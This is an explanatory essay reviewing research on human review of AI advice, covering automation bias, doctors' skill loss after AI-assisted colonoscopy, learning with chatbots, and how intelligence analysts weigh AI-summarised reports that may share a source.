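When the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing designs were right more than three times as often as those who saw its advice immediately, but still much less often than people without an AI. Over all questions, the forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy, apparently because they also made people reject some good advice. The AI's suggestions were wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that when the suggestions were right, participants were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing.

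If those estimates held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI was wrong one time in 20, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points. The estimates are rough, and the loss on questions with good advice could be due to chance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpreted the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions. Similarly, the Turkish emergency doctors read each X-ray before they saw the AI's output, and they often ordered no scan even after a correct alert.

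The experiment cannot show that deciding first is better than waiting or asking for advice, because the table combines the three designs and the researchers found no significant differences between them. The designs also did not help everyone equally. The stricter measure also required the best substitute. By that measure, when the AI's advice was wrong, the designs raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

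Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that protected them best, but the evidence is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on a five-point scale for trust (3.7 compared with 3.9) and for wanting to use the system often (3.6 compared with 3.8), but neither difference was statistically significant. A clearer finding was that participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a hospital lets its doctors choose the version they prefer, they may therefore choose one whose advice they rarely check.

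### Making accuracy matter to the reviewer

The designs so far make checking easier or make it harder to avoid. An employer can also change what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. After their flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check more when they have to answer for their work (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000). Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

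Money had a similar effect in the maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 participants large mazes and paid them a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. With the larger bonus, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The rule above may explain this. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a reliable check is worth 10 cents when the bonus is 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it is one cent.

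In most real work, the person who checks the machine's advice is not the one harmed by an error. A radiologist spends the extra minute checking a scan, but it is the patient who suffers if a cancer is missed. She may therefore skip a check that is well worth making for the patient. Accountability brings her interests closer to the patient's by making her bear some of the consequences of an error. But it could backfire if she has to answer for the wrong thing. If her managers criticise her for wrongly overriding the machine but excuse her for following it into a mistake, she has a good reason to follow it. If she also has a target for the number of cases per hour, every check makes that target harder to meet.

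### Language models and reasons that people can check

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs nevertheless gained more over people working alone when the AI explained itself. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' findings, because if the AI is better than the person, an explanation that only persuades will still make the pair do better than the person alone. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their comparisons of this kind do not establish causes.

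In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes a more direct test by Kim and colleagues (2025). He reports that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. He also cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), in which people made better decisions when the AI showed them comparable examples, but not when it showed how much each feature had counted. These results fit the maze experiments, since a source or a comparable case gives people something to check the answer against, which a written argument mostly does not.

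Lumbroso is concerned with AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software. Several ask a person to approve each command, although the person cannot realistically judge its consequences in the time available. Someone who understands nothing can satisfy this requirement by approving everything. He proposes that the record should include, for every important choice, the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently.

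Suppose an agent reports that it kept the newer of two versions of a program. The reviewer can't judge that choice from the report alone. If the agent adds that the older version still calls a service that no longer exists, she can look for the call to check whether the reason is true. She can also predict what the agent should do if the older version did not contain the call, and test whether it does. Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples from his own projects, which he calls illustrations, not controlled evidence. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers with such records catch more errors.

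### Whether to remove the reviewer

When the machine is already better than the person, none of these remedies reliably makes the two together better than the machine alone. That is a reason to let the machine decide alone. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 73% of the time by itself and 69% of the time when paired with a person. The 1,000-case example at the start showed a similar loss with a more accurate machine. If these were diagnoses, four more patients in every hundred would receive a wrong one with a human reviewer than without, and the hospital would have paid for the reviewer's time. A defence of human review therefore has to explain what benefit to patients justifies the extra errors.

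Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it can be right to keep a less accurate person in the process if she prevents rare but very serious mistakes. This defence depends on evidence that she does prevent them. In the eye-tracking study, the NHS readers missed many cancers that the software had not marked, which are the errors a hospital would most want a reviewer to catch.

A second answer is that reviewers do things an accuracy score does not measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes among these recognising that a system has failed, spotting malicious manipulation, and judging whether a result is just. A machine's accuracy on ordinary test cases is weak evidence of how it will perform after someone has tampered with it or its inputs have changed. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems partly because technical safeguards cannot remove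 every risk.

Putting a person in the process does not guarantee any of this. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score but could depart from it, and used that discretion in racially patterned ways. The rules did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it creates an illusion of human control.

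Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. Unfair treatment of a group may be visible only across many decisions. An organisation could therefore stop reviewing each case and still look for such patterns, but it would need someone with the authority to reopen a decision when the person affected objects.

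It could also divide the cases between people and the machine. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 in which it was most confident. If it had decided those, and people had decided the other 25 without help at their average accuracy of 82%, the total would have been about 89%, the same as people achieved by going through all 50 with the AI's answers in front of them. People would probably have done somewhat worse than their average, since the AI's difficult cases may be difficult for them too, but they would have had half as many reviews to read.

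There is little direct evidence on assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 review did this. Their average result was positive, but it could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better in both comparisons, though this too is a pattern across different experiments.

To choose between these arrangements, an organisation needs to know how accurate the machine, its staff and the two together are on its own cases. The staff's accuracy without the AI is the easiest to lose track of, because they rarely work without it once it is in use. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring it through regular tests with the AI switched off. They have tried their method only in a computer simulation. In a real workplace, such tests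 would also show whether staff are getting worse at the task.

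## Whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI

Four Polish clinics have come close to running such a test. In late 2021 they began using AI on some days and not on others, so researchers could compare how their endoscopists worked without it before and after the clinics introduced it. Endoscopists are doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. In a colonoscopy, they search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if left in place.

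### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. All four were in a trial of an AI that marked suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination, and whether it was on depended on the date. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

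The researchers compared adenoma detection rates, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In roughly the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In a similar period afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the 734 colonoscopies they did with AI, the rate was 25.3%, also below the original rate, although chance could explain that difference.

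The detection rate is not a direct measure of skill, because nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor missed. It depends on the patients as well:

detection rate = *p* × *d*,

where *p* is the share of patients who have an adenoma and *d* is the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient. Suppose 40% of the Polish patients had adenomas. The doctors would then have detected 71% of these patients before the AI arrived and 56% afterwards. But the rate would have fallen just as far if the doctors had stayed equally good and the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from 40% to about 32%.

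### Patients, workload and attention

The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They could not adjust for every difference, partly because they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, were about equally common in both periods. If the later patients had simply been healthier, they would probably have had fewer of these too, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth.

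Rosenbluth's news article *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* raises another possibility, that the doctors paid less attention to each colonoscopy because they did about twice as many after the AI arrived. The number in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. This was mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

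The fall was also very uneven. These are the rates without AI, with the later ones worked out from the study's totals:

| Clinic | Before the AI arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some luck, and its next rate will tend to be lower whatever it does. That could explain why the two clinics with the highest rates fell furthest. It explains the fall across all four less well, unless the group as a whole was lucky in the first period. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never received the AI, so it is unclear whether rates were falling anyway.

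Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and the number they did unaided fell only from 795 to 648. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out a change in skill unrelated to the AI, but it applies equally to the idea that the AI eroded their skills.

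A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. A doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively even when the AI is off. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's lead researchers, said the team could not tell whether the doctors had seen less without the AI or had done the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report. If attention is the cause, doctors might correct the problem as soon as they hear about it, whereas a lost skill takes retraining.

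Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the study. They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn to others, such as checking that the camera sees every part of the intestine wall. But better coverage should reveal more adenomas, and the doctors found fewer, so any benefit would have to lie in something the study did not measure. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

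### Later results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more, rather than those with an adenoma, which a laboratory has to confirm.

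| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates, so they pulled the group's rate down less than before. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase.

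This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to miss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

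A Japanese hospital provides a closer match, because its doctors kept working both with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, when half of the hospital's examination rooms had the software. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI, and this study had no group without access to AI either.

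Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. She also writes that the evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine. That claim is too strong for colonoscopy, because one study found a decline that could have several causes and two others found no decline.

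### Never learning, and learning the wrong thing

Deskilling can happen only to someone who already has the skill. A trainee who uses AI from the start may never acquire it. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) call this never-skilling in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* and regard it as the greater long-term threat to medical education. A trainee may also learn the wrong habits, which is sometimes called mis-skilling. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that endoscopists who use AI may look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They add that the software does little to improve detection of serrated polyps, which are harder to see. A trainee who learned to search by following the marks could therefore keep missing those polyps when working without the software.

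To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people before and after they use AI. To detect never-skilling, they can compare learners who had AI with learners who did not. Wrong habits may not show up in an overall score, so researchers would have to check whether people's mistakes resemble the AI's.

The best evidence on never-skilling comes from outside medicine. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. After a mathematics lesson, some students practised with their notes and textbooks, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint version scored 127% higher. All of them then took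 an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as that group.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. Those with the assistant had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Centrum.cz reports that developers who asked the assistant follow-up questions and requested explanations did better than those who simply used its code. The experimenters did not assign people to these ways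 of working, so the more curious developers might have learned more in any case.

Both experiments measured learning soon after the practice session, so neither shows what happens over years of training. The evidence from endoscopy is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors were no worse after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so they had already learned the basics without AI.

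Oettl and colleagues argue that AI teaches doctors as they work, because they have to confirm or override each suggestion. Their main example is a study in which trainee radiologists who used AI made fewer errors in scoring chest X-rays. This shows that the trainees performed better with AI, as the Turkish students did during practice. It would take a test without AI to show whether the trainees had learned anything.

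### Whether the lost skill would matter

A reviewer's job is to catch the machine's errors but, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, the machine takes over the work that would have kept her in practice. Even a modest loss of skill could matter. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer changed 45 of the machine's correct answers to wrong ones. If she also corrects 50 of its errors, the pair gets five more cases right than the machine alone, but if she loses some skill and corrects only 40, the pair gets five fewer. Her employer could easily overlook the decline, because the worse she performs without the machine, the more it appears to help her.

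Some doctors doubt that such losses matter. In Rosenbluth's article, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without doing harm. Doctors in the 18th century examined hearts and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do. Oettl and colleagues compare medical AI to the calculator, which freed mathematicians to work on harder problems. They add that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine does a whole task by itself.

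This seems the wrong way round. While a person still has to correct the machine, her skill is one of the system's safeguards. If the machine did the whole task reliably, she would need the skill only during a breakdown, just as nobody depends on an accountant's mental arithmetic to catch a calculator's mistakes. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London whom Rosenbluth also quotes, adds that AI differs from a stethoscope because developers train an algorithm at a particular time, its performance can change as the world does, and people have to keep checking that it still works. A small group of specialists could do this checking, so not every endoscopist has to keep the skill, but a hospital would need to maintain that group deliberately.

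Whether patients benefit overall also depends on how often the AI is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection rates by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If working with AI also lowered endoscopists' detection rate without it by 6 points, as may have happened in Poland, the average patient would still benefit as long as the AI was on in more than about 43% of colonoscopies.

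The true gain could be smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that in some trials, the doctors in the comparison group were doing worse than usual because they also worked with AI on other days. If this lowered the comparison rate by 6 points, the gain over the doctors' original performance would be only 2.1 points, and the AI would have to be on about three-quarters of the time to offset the loss when it is off. However, this effect is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. Sánchez describes one trial in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, more than twice the size of the fall in the Polish study.

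### Moral deskilling and military judgment

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling from craft to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argued that people learn to notice what matters morally in a situation, and to act on it, through repeated practice. If a technology takes away opportunities to practice, they may lose the ability or never develop it. She calls this moral deskilling and gives autonomous weapons as one example.

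Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, apply the idea to military decision-support systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They begin with Aristotle's concept of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge what one ought to do in a particular case. Rules cannot fully supply this ability because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Aristotle also thought that people form their character through habit, becoming just by doing just acts. Ringquist and Thompson conclude that a commander who repeatedly defers to a machine likewise forms a habit of accepting recommendations without reflection. Even a system that makes decisions more accurate and less biased could leave the commander less able to exercise judgment when the system fails or faces a situation it was not designed for.

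Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no measurements to support it. They discuss the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza as an example of faster decisions, but explicitly decline to say whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill. Commanders could get worse at judging whether an attack is proportionate without anyone noticing, because no test can confirm their judgment the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. An attack is proportionate if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

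Some uses of AI preserve moral practice. A system that sorts sensor data might give a commander more time to consider whether an attack would be right, but she has little to consider if the system gives her a finished recommendation and a few seconds to approve it. Ringquist and Thompson do not want armies to reject useful tools, and note that ignoring one that would improve decisions can be imprudent. Training exercises are a better place for commanders to practise their judgment than war, where using a less accurate system for that purpose would be unacceptable if civilians would die as a result.

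### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions and formal competence tests for trainees. Pilots already receive special training to keep up their skill at tasks the autopilot does for them. None of the letters about the Polish study cites a trial showing that practising without AI protects endoscopists' skills.

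The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI would prevent a loss of skill. Its doctors worked without AI almost half of the time, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, switching it off regularly was not enough to prevent the decline. Doctors might also need to find out what they had missed, which they can't learn from an ordinary colonoscopy.

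If AI really raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, then for every 100 colonoscopies that doctors do without it to keep in practice, about eight more patients will go home with adenomas that would otherwise have been found. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations. It could show them videos in which experts have already located the polyps, including some that the software missed, and tell them straight away which ones they overlooked. This would exercise their ability to spot polyps, though not their handling of the camera.

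Recorded cases would also make it easier to measure each doctor's skill. In 100 colonoscopies, chance alone can move a doctor's detection rate about nine points in either direction, so a hospital could not reliably detect a six-point fall in one doctor's rate. If every doctor watched the same videos, differences between patients would not distort the comparison.

For trainees, the main question is when to introduce AI. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first, because trainees found more polyps with it. The experiments with students and programmers suggest more caution with people who are still learning the basics. A teaching hospital could require trainees to reach a set standard without AI before they use it, or give them a version that shows what they missed only after they have searched themselves. The Turkish experiment supports the second approach, since students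 who received hints instead of answers did no worse in the exam than students without AI. A standard for unaided work would be harder to set in intelligence analysis, where trainees may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right.

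## Intelligence analysts and sources they cannot inspect

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment about something a government cannot observe directly, such as whether another state is preparing an attack. Analysts write assessments for the ministers, officials and commanders who have to decide what to do. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Analysts can check the answer to a puzzle, such as where an enemy has put its tanks, once they have the right information, but a mystery, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, has no answer yet.

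Radiologists can compare their readings with biopsies, but analysts seldom get such clear feedback. If a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the action may have prevented the attack.

### What American standards require

Since readers can rarely check an assessment against the facts, American intelligence agencies have rules about how analysts must show their reasoning. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces these rules to a mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

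Under the main current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts have to describe the quality of their sources and separate what the sources reported from what they themselves assume or conclude. They also have to assess plausible alternative explanations and explain how uncertain they are. To express likelihood, they use a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
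| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. An analyst might think an attack likely but have little confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University report that agencies have applied confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them.

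A companion text, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), covers citations. Analysts must provide endnotes and should cite the most original source that has the relevant information. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of the evidence as a whole, including which sources meaningfully corroborate one another.

### What the agencies use in 2026

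In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also described plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts with basic tasks but not do their thinking for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human was involved. This is a stronger claim, because an analyst can still check and correct a report that AI has drafted.

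The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes tools already in use. The CIA's OSIRIS uses language models to summarise publicly available material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. Software at the National Security Agency identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can focus on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted messages. The article also reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but does not identify those products.

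British agencies have disclosed less about their current tools. In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote in the Financial Times that their agencies were using generative AI for work such as summarising material and finding important items in large volumes of data. The Dstl guide covers how to design and evaluate such tools, not which ones British analysts now have. These statements show that intelligence agencies use AI to summarise, translate and draft, but not how accurate it is or how often anyone checks it.

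ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, has applied to American intelligence agencies since January 2025. Under it, staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. When relevant, agencies must also design their AI so that analysts can comply with the standards on analysis and sourcing.

### From an informant to a minister

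Suppose a government wants to know whether another country has restarted a chemical-weapons plant. An engineer who lives nearby sees lorries arriving at night, concludes that it has, and tells an intelligence officer. The officer reports this but withholds the engineer's name to protect him. The engineer has also told a cousin abroad, who passes the story to a friendly foreign intelligence service and to a journalist. That service sends the government a report without revealing its source, and the journalist publishes an article.

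An AI system processes these documents along with thousands of others. According to its summary, a human source, a partner service and the press all indicate that the plant has restarted. The summary is accurate and links to all three documents. An analyst concludes that the plant has "almost certainly" restarted, and a minister reads her conclusion in a one-page brief.

Each of these people relies on reasons they cannot inspect. The officer did not see the lorries. The analyst does not know who the engineer is, what the partner service's report is based on, or why the software selected these three documents. The minister has only the analyst's conclusion and whatever she wrote to support it.

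Much of this dependence is older than AI. Even an analyst who read all three documents in full might miss the connection, because both services concealed their source. But the AI summary can also leave out a clue, such as an unusual phrase that appears in two of the reports. It may also replace a conversation in which the officer would have told her that the foreign report sounded like his own engineer. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, cite interviews suggesting that AI platforms could lose this kind of background knowledge, which analysts usually pass on by word of mouth.

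### Three reports or one source

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing connection matters. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

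Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the plant has restarted, and each report is four times as likely if it has restarted as if it has not. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

On the American scale, 98% is "almost certain", while 80% is on the border between "likely" and "very likely". The chance that the plant is idle is 20%, about 13 times the 1.5% that the analyst's calculation implies. A minister might order an air strike if the risk of hitting an idle plant were 1.5%, but not if it were 20%.

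The analyst should lower her figure even if she only suspects a common source. Suppose a source of this kind reports a restart 80% of the time if there has been one and 20% of the time if there has not, which gives a ratio of four. Suppose also that, before reading the reports, she thinks they are as likely to share one source as to be independent. If the plant has restarted, the chance of three reports of a restart is half of 80% plus half of 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 65.6%. If it has not, the same calculation gives 10.4%. The odds of a restart are therefore about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%.

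That is below the midpoint between 80% and 98% because agreement is itself evidence of a common source, since independent reports sometimes conflict and copies never do. Even if she had put the chance of a common source at only 10%, the result would be about 95%, and the risk of being wrong would be three times what she had calculated.

The Iraq estimate shows that many reports can rest on very little evidence. In 2005, a presidential commission found that nearly everything American agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological-weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball. His claims, which proved false, had gone out in almost 100 reports. An outdated entry in a target file can mislead in a similar way if several later checks rely on it.

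### Hardwig on knowing at second hand

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic account of such cases in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He challenged the idea that a rational person believes only what she herself has evidence for. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Each had to rely on the others' work for parts of the result.

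Hardwig's central principle is that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even if A doesn't have B's reasons and couldn't understand them. Deferring can even be more rational than thinking for oneself, because a layperson will often do worse than an expert on a technical question. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or in cases like the physics paper only the group knows.

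The minister seems to meet his condition. She has good reasons to think that a trained analyst has good reasons, and the analyst has good reasons to take each report seriously. Yet the figure of 98% is wrong, because the three reports rest on the same reasons. The principle covers when people may rely on someone else's reasons, but not how to count those reasons when several reports repeat them. Alvin Goldman similarly argued, in a 2001 article on how laypeople can choose between experts, that an expert who simply repeats whatever another believes adds no evidence by agreeing.

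AI raises a further difficulty, because Hardwig's B is a person who has reasons. A summarising program may not have reasons for what it produces, even if people have reasons to accept its output. Philosophers disagree about what would make it legitimate to depend on such a system.

### Whether a proven record is enough

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in "Grounds for Trust" (2018) that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without being able to follow how it reached them. They were writing about scientific simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to inspect. In their view, a scientist may believe the results if the process is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can include tests of the program, checks that its results hold up under different assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and its builders'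 expertise. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

Suppose the agency has checked 1,000 sentences from the AI's summaries against the original documents and found 990 accurate. That record would not have helped the analyst, because every sentence about the plant was accurate too. The agency also needs to know how often the summaries make it clear when several reports share a source.

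An agency could find out by putting together test files in which it already knows whether two reports have the same source. Dstl's researchers found experiments on intelligence analysis less useful than they had hoped, partly because analysts rarely know what would have happened if they had acted differently. But whether two reports share a source is a question with a definite answer. If a test of 100 files produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

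The test files would also have to include deliberate deception. A hostile state that knows analysts look for corroboration has a reason to plant the same story in several places. Durán and Formanek's view can allow for this, since they ask for more than a high score. But their view justifies relying on a tool only for tasks and conditions like those in which someone has tested it.

### Whether trust belongs only to people

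Annette Baier's account of trust implies that even a perfect record would justify only reliance. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), she described trust as reliance on another's good will, which leaves the person who trusts vulnerable if that good will is missing. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, but someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Her example was the philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have let them down.

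Mark Ryan applied this distinction to AI in "In AI We Trust" (2020). He argued that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it in the full sense, because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot bear responsibility. He also warned that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Part of this dispute is about the word "trust", which psychologists also apply to machines, and that part matters less than the question of who owes the minister an explanation.

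If the plant turns out to be idle, she may have a grievance against the analyst who wrote "almost certainly", the manager who approved the tool, or a supplier who claimed that it could compare sources, but not against the software itself. Baier and Ryan's view supports the rule in ODNI's Directive 505 that staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI.

However, it does not correct the 98%. An honest and careful analyst, whom the minister had good reason to trust, could still have missed the common source. If she could not have discovered it, blaming her would also be unfair.

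### Whether the reasons must be open to challenge

A more demanding view is that people may depend on an expert only if they, or someone acting for them, can question the expert's reasons. They need not understand everything, but they must be able to ask what supports a particular claim and have a competent person check the answer. In the plant example, it would be enough to ask how many people saw the lorries. The answer would reduce the probability from 98% to 80%, without anyone having to understand how the AI works.

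The right to ask is of little use without access to the evidence. If the analyst asks a language model whether the three reports are independent, it may produce a confident "yes" because nothing in the documents suggests otherwise. She needs the records of where the reports came from, and if the foreign service refuses to share them, she should not assume that the reports are independent. She can tell the minister that a restart is almost certain if they are independent, but only about 80% likely if they are not. Directive 203 already requires analysts to explain how their judgments depend on assumptions.

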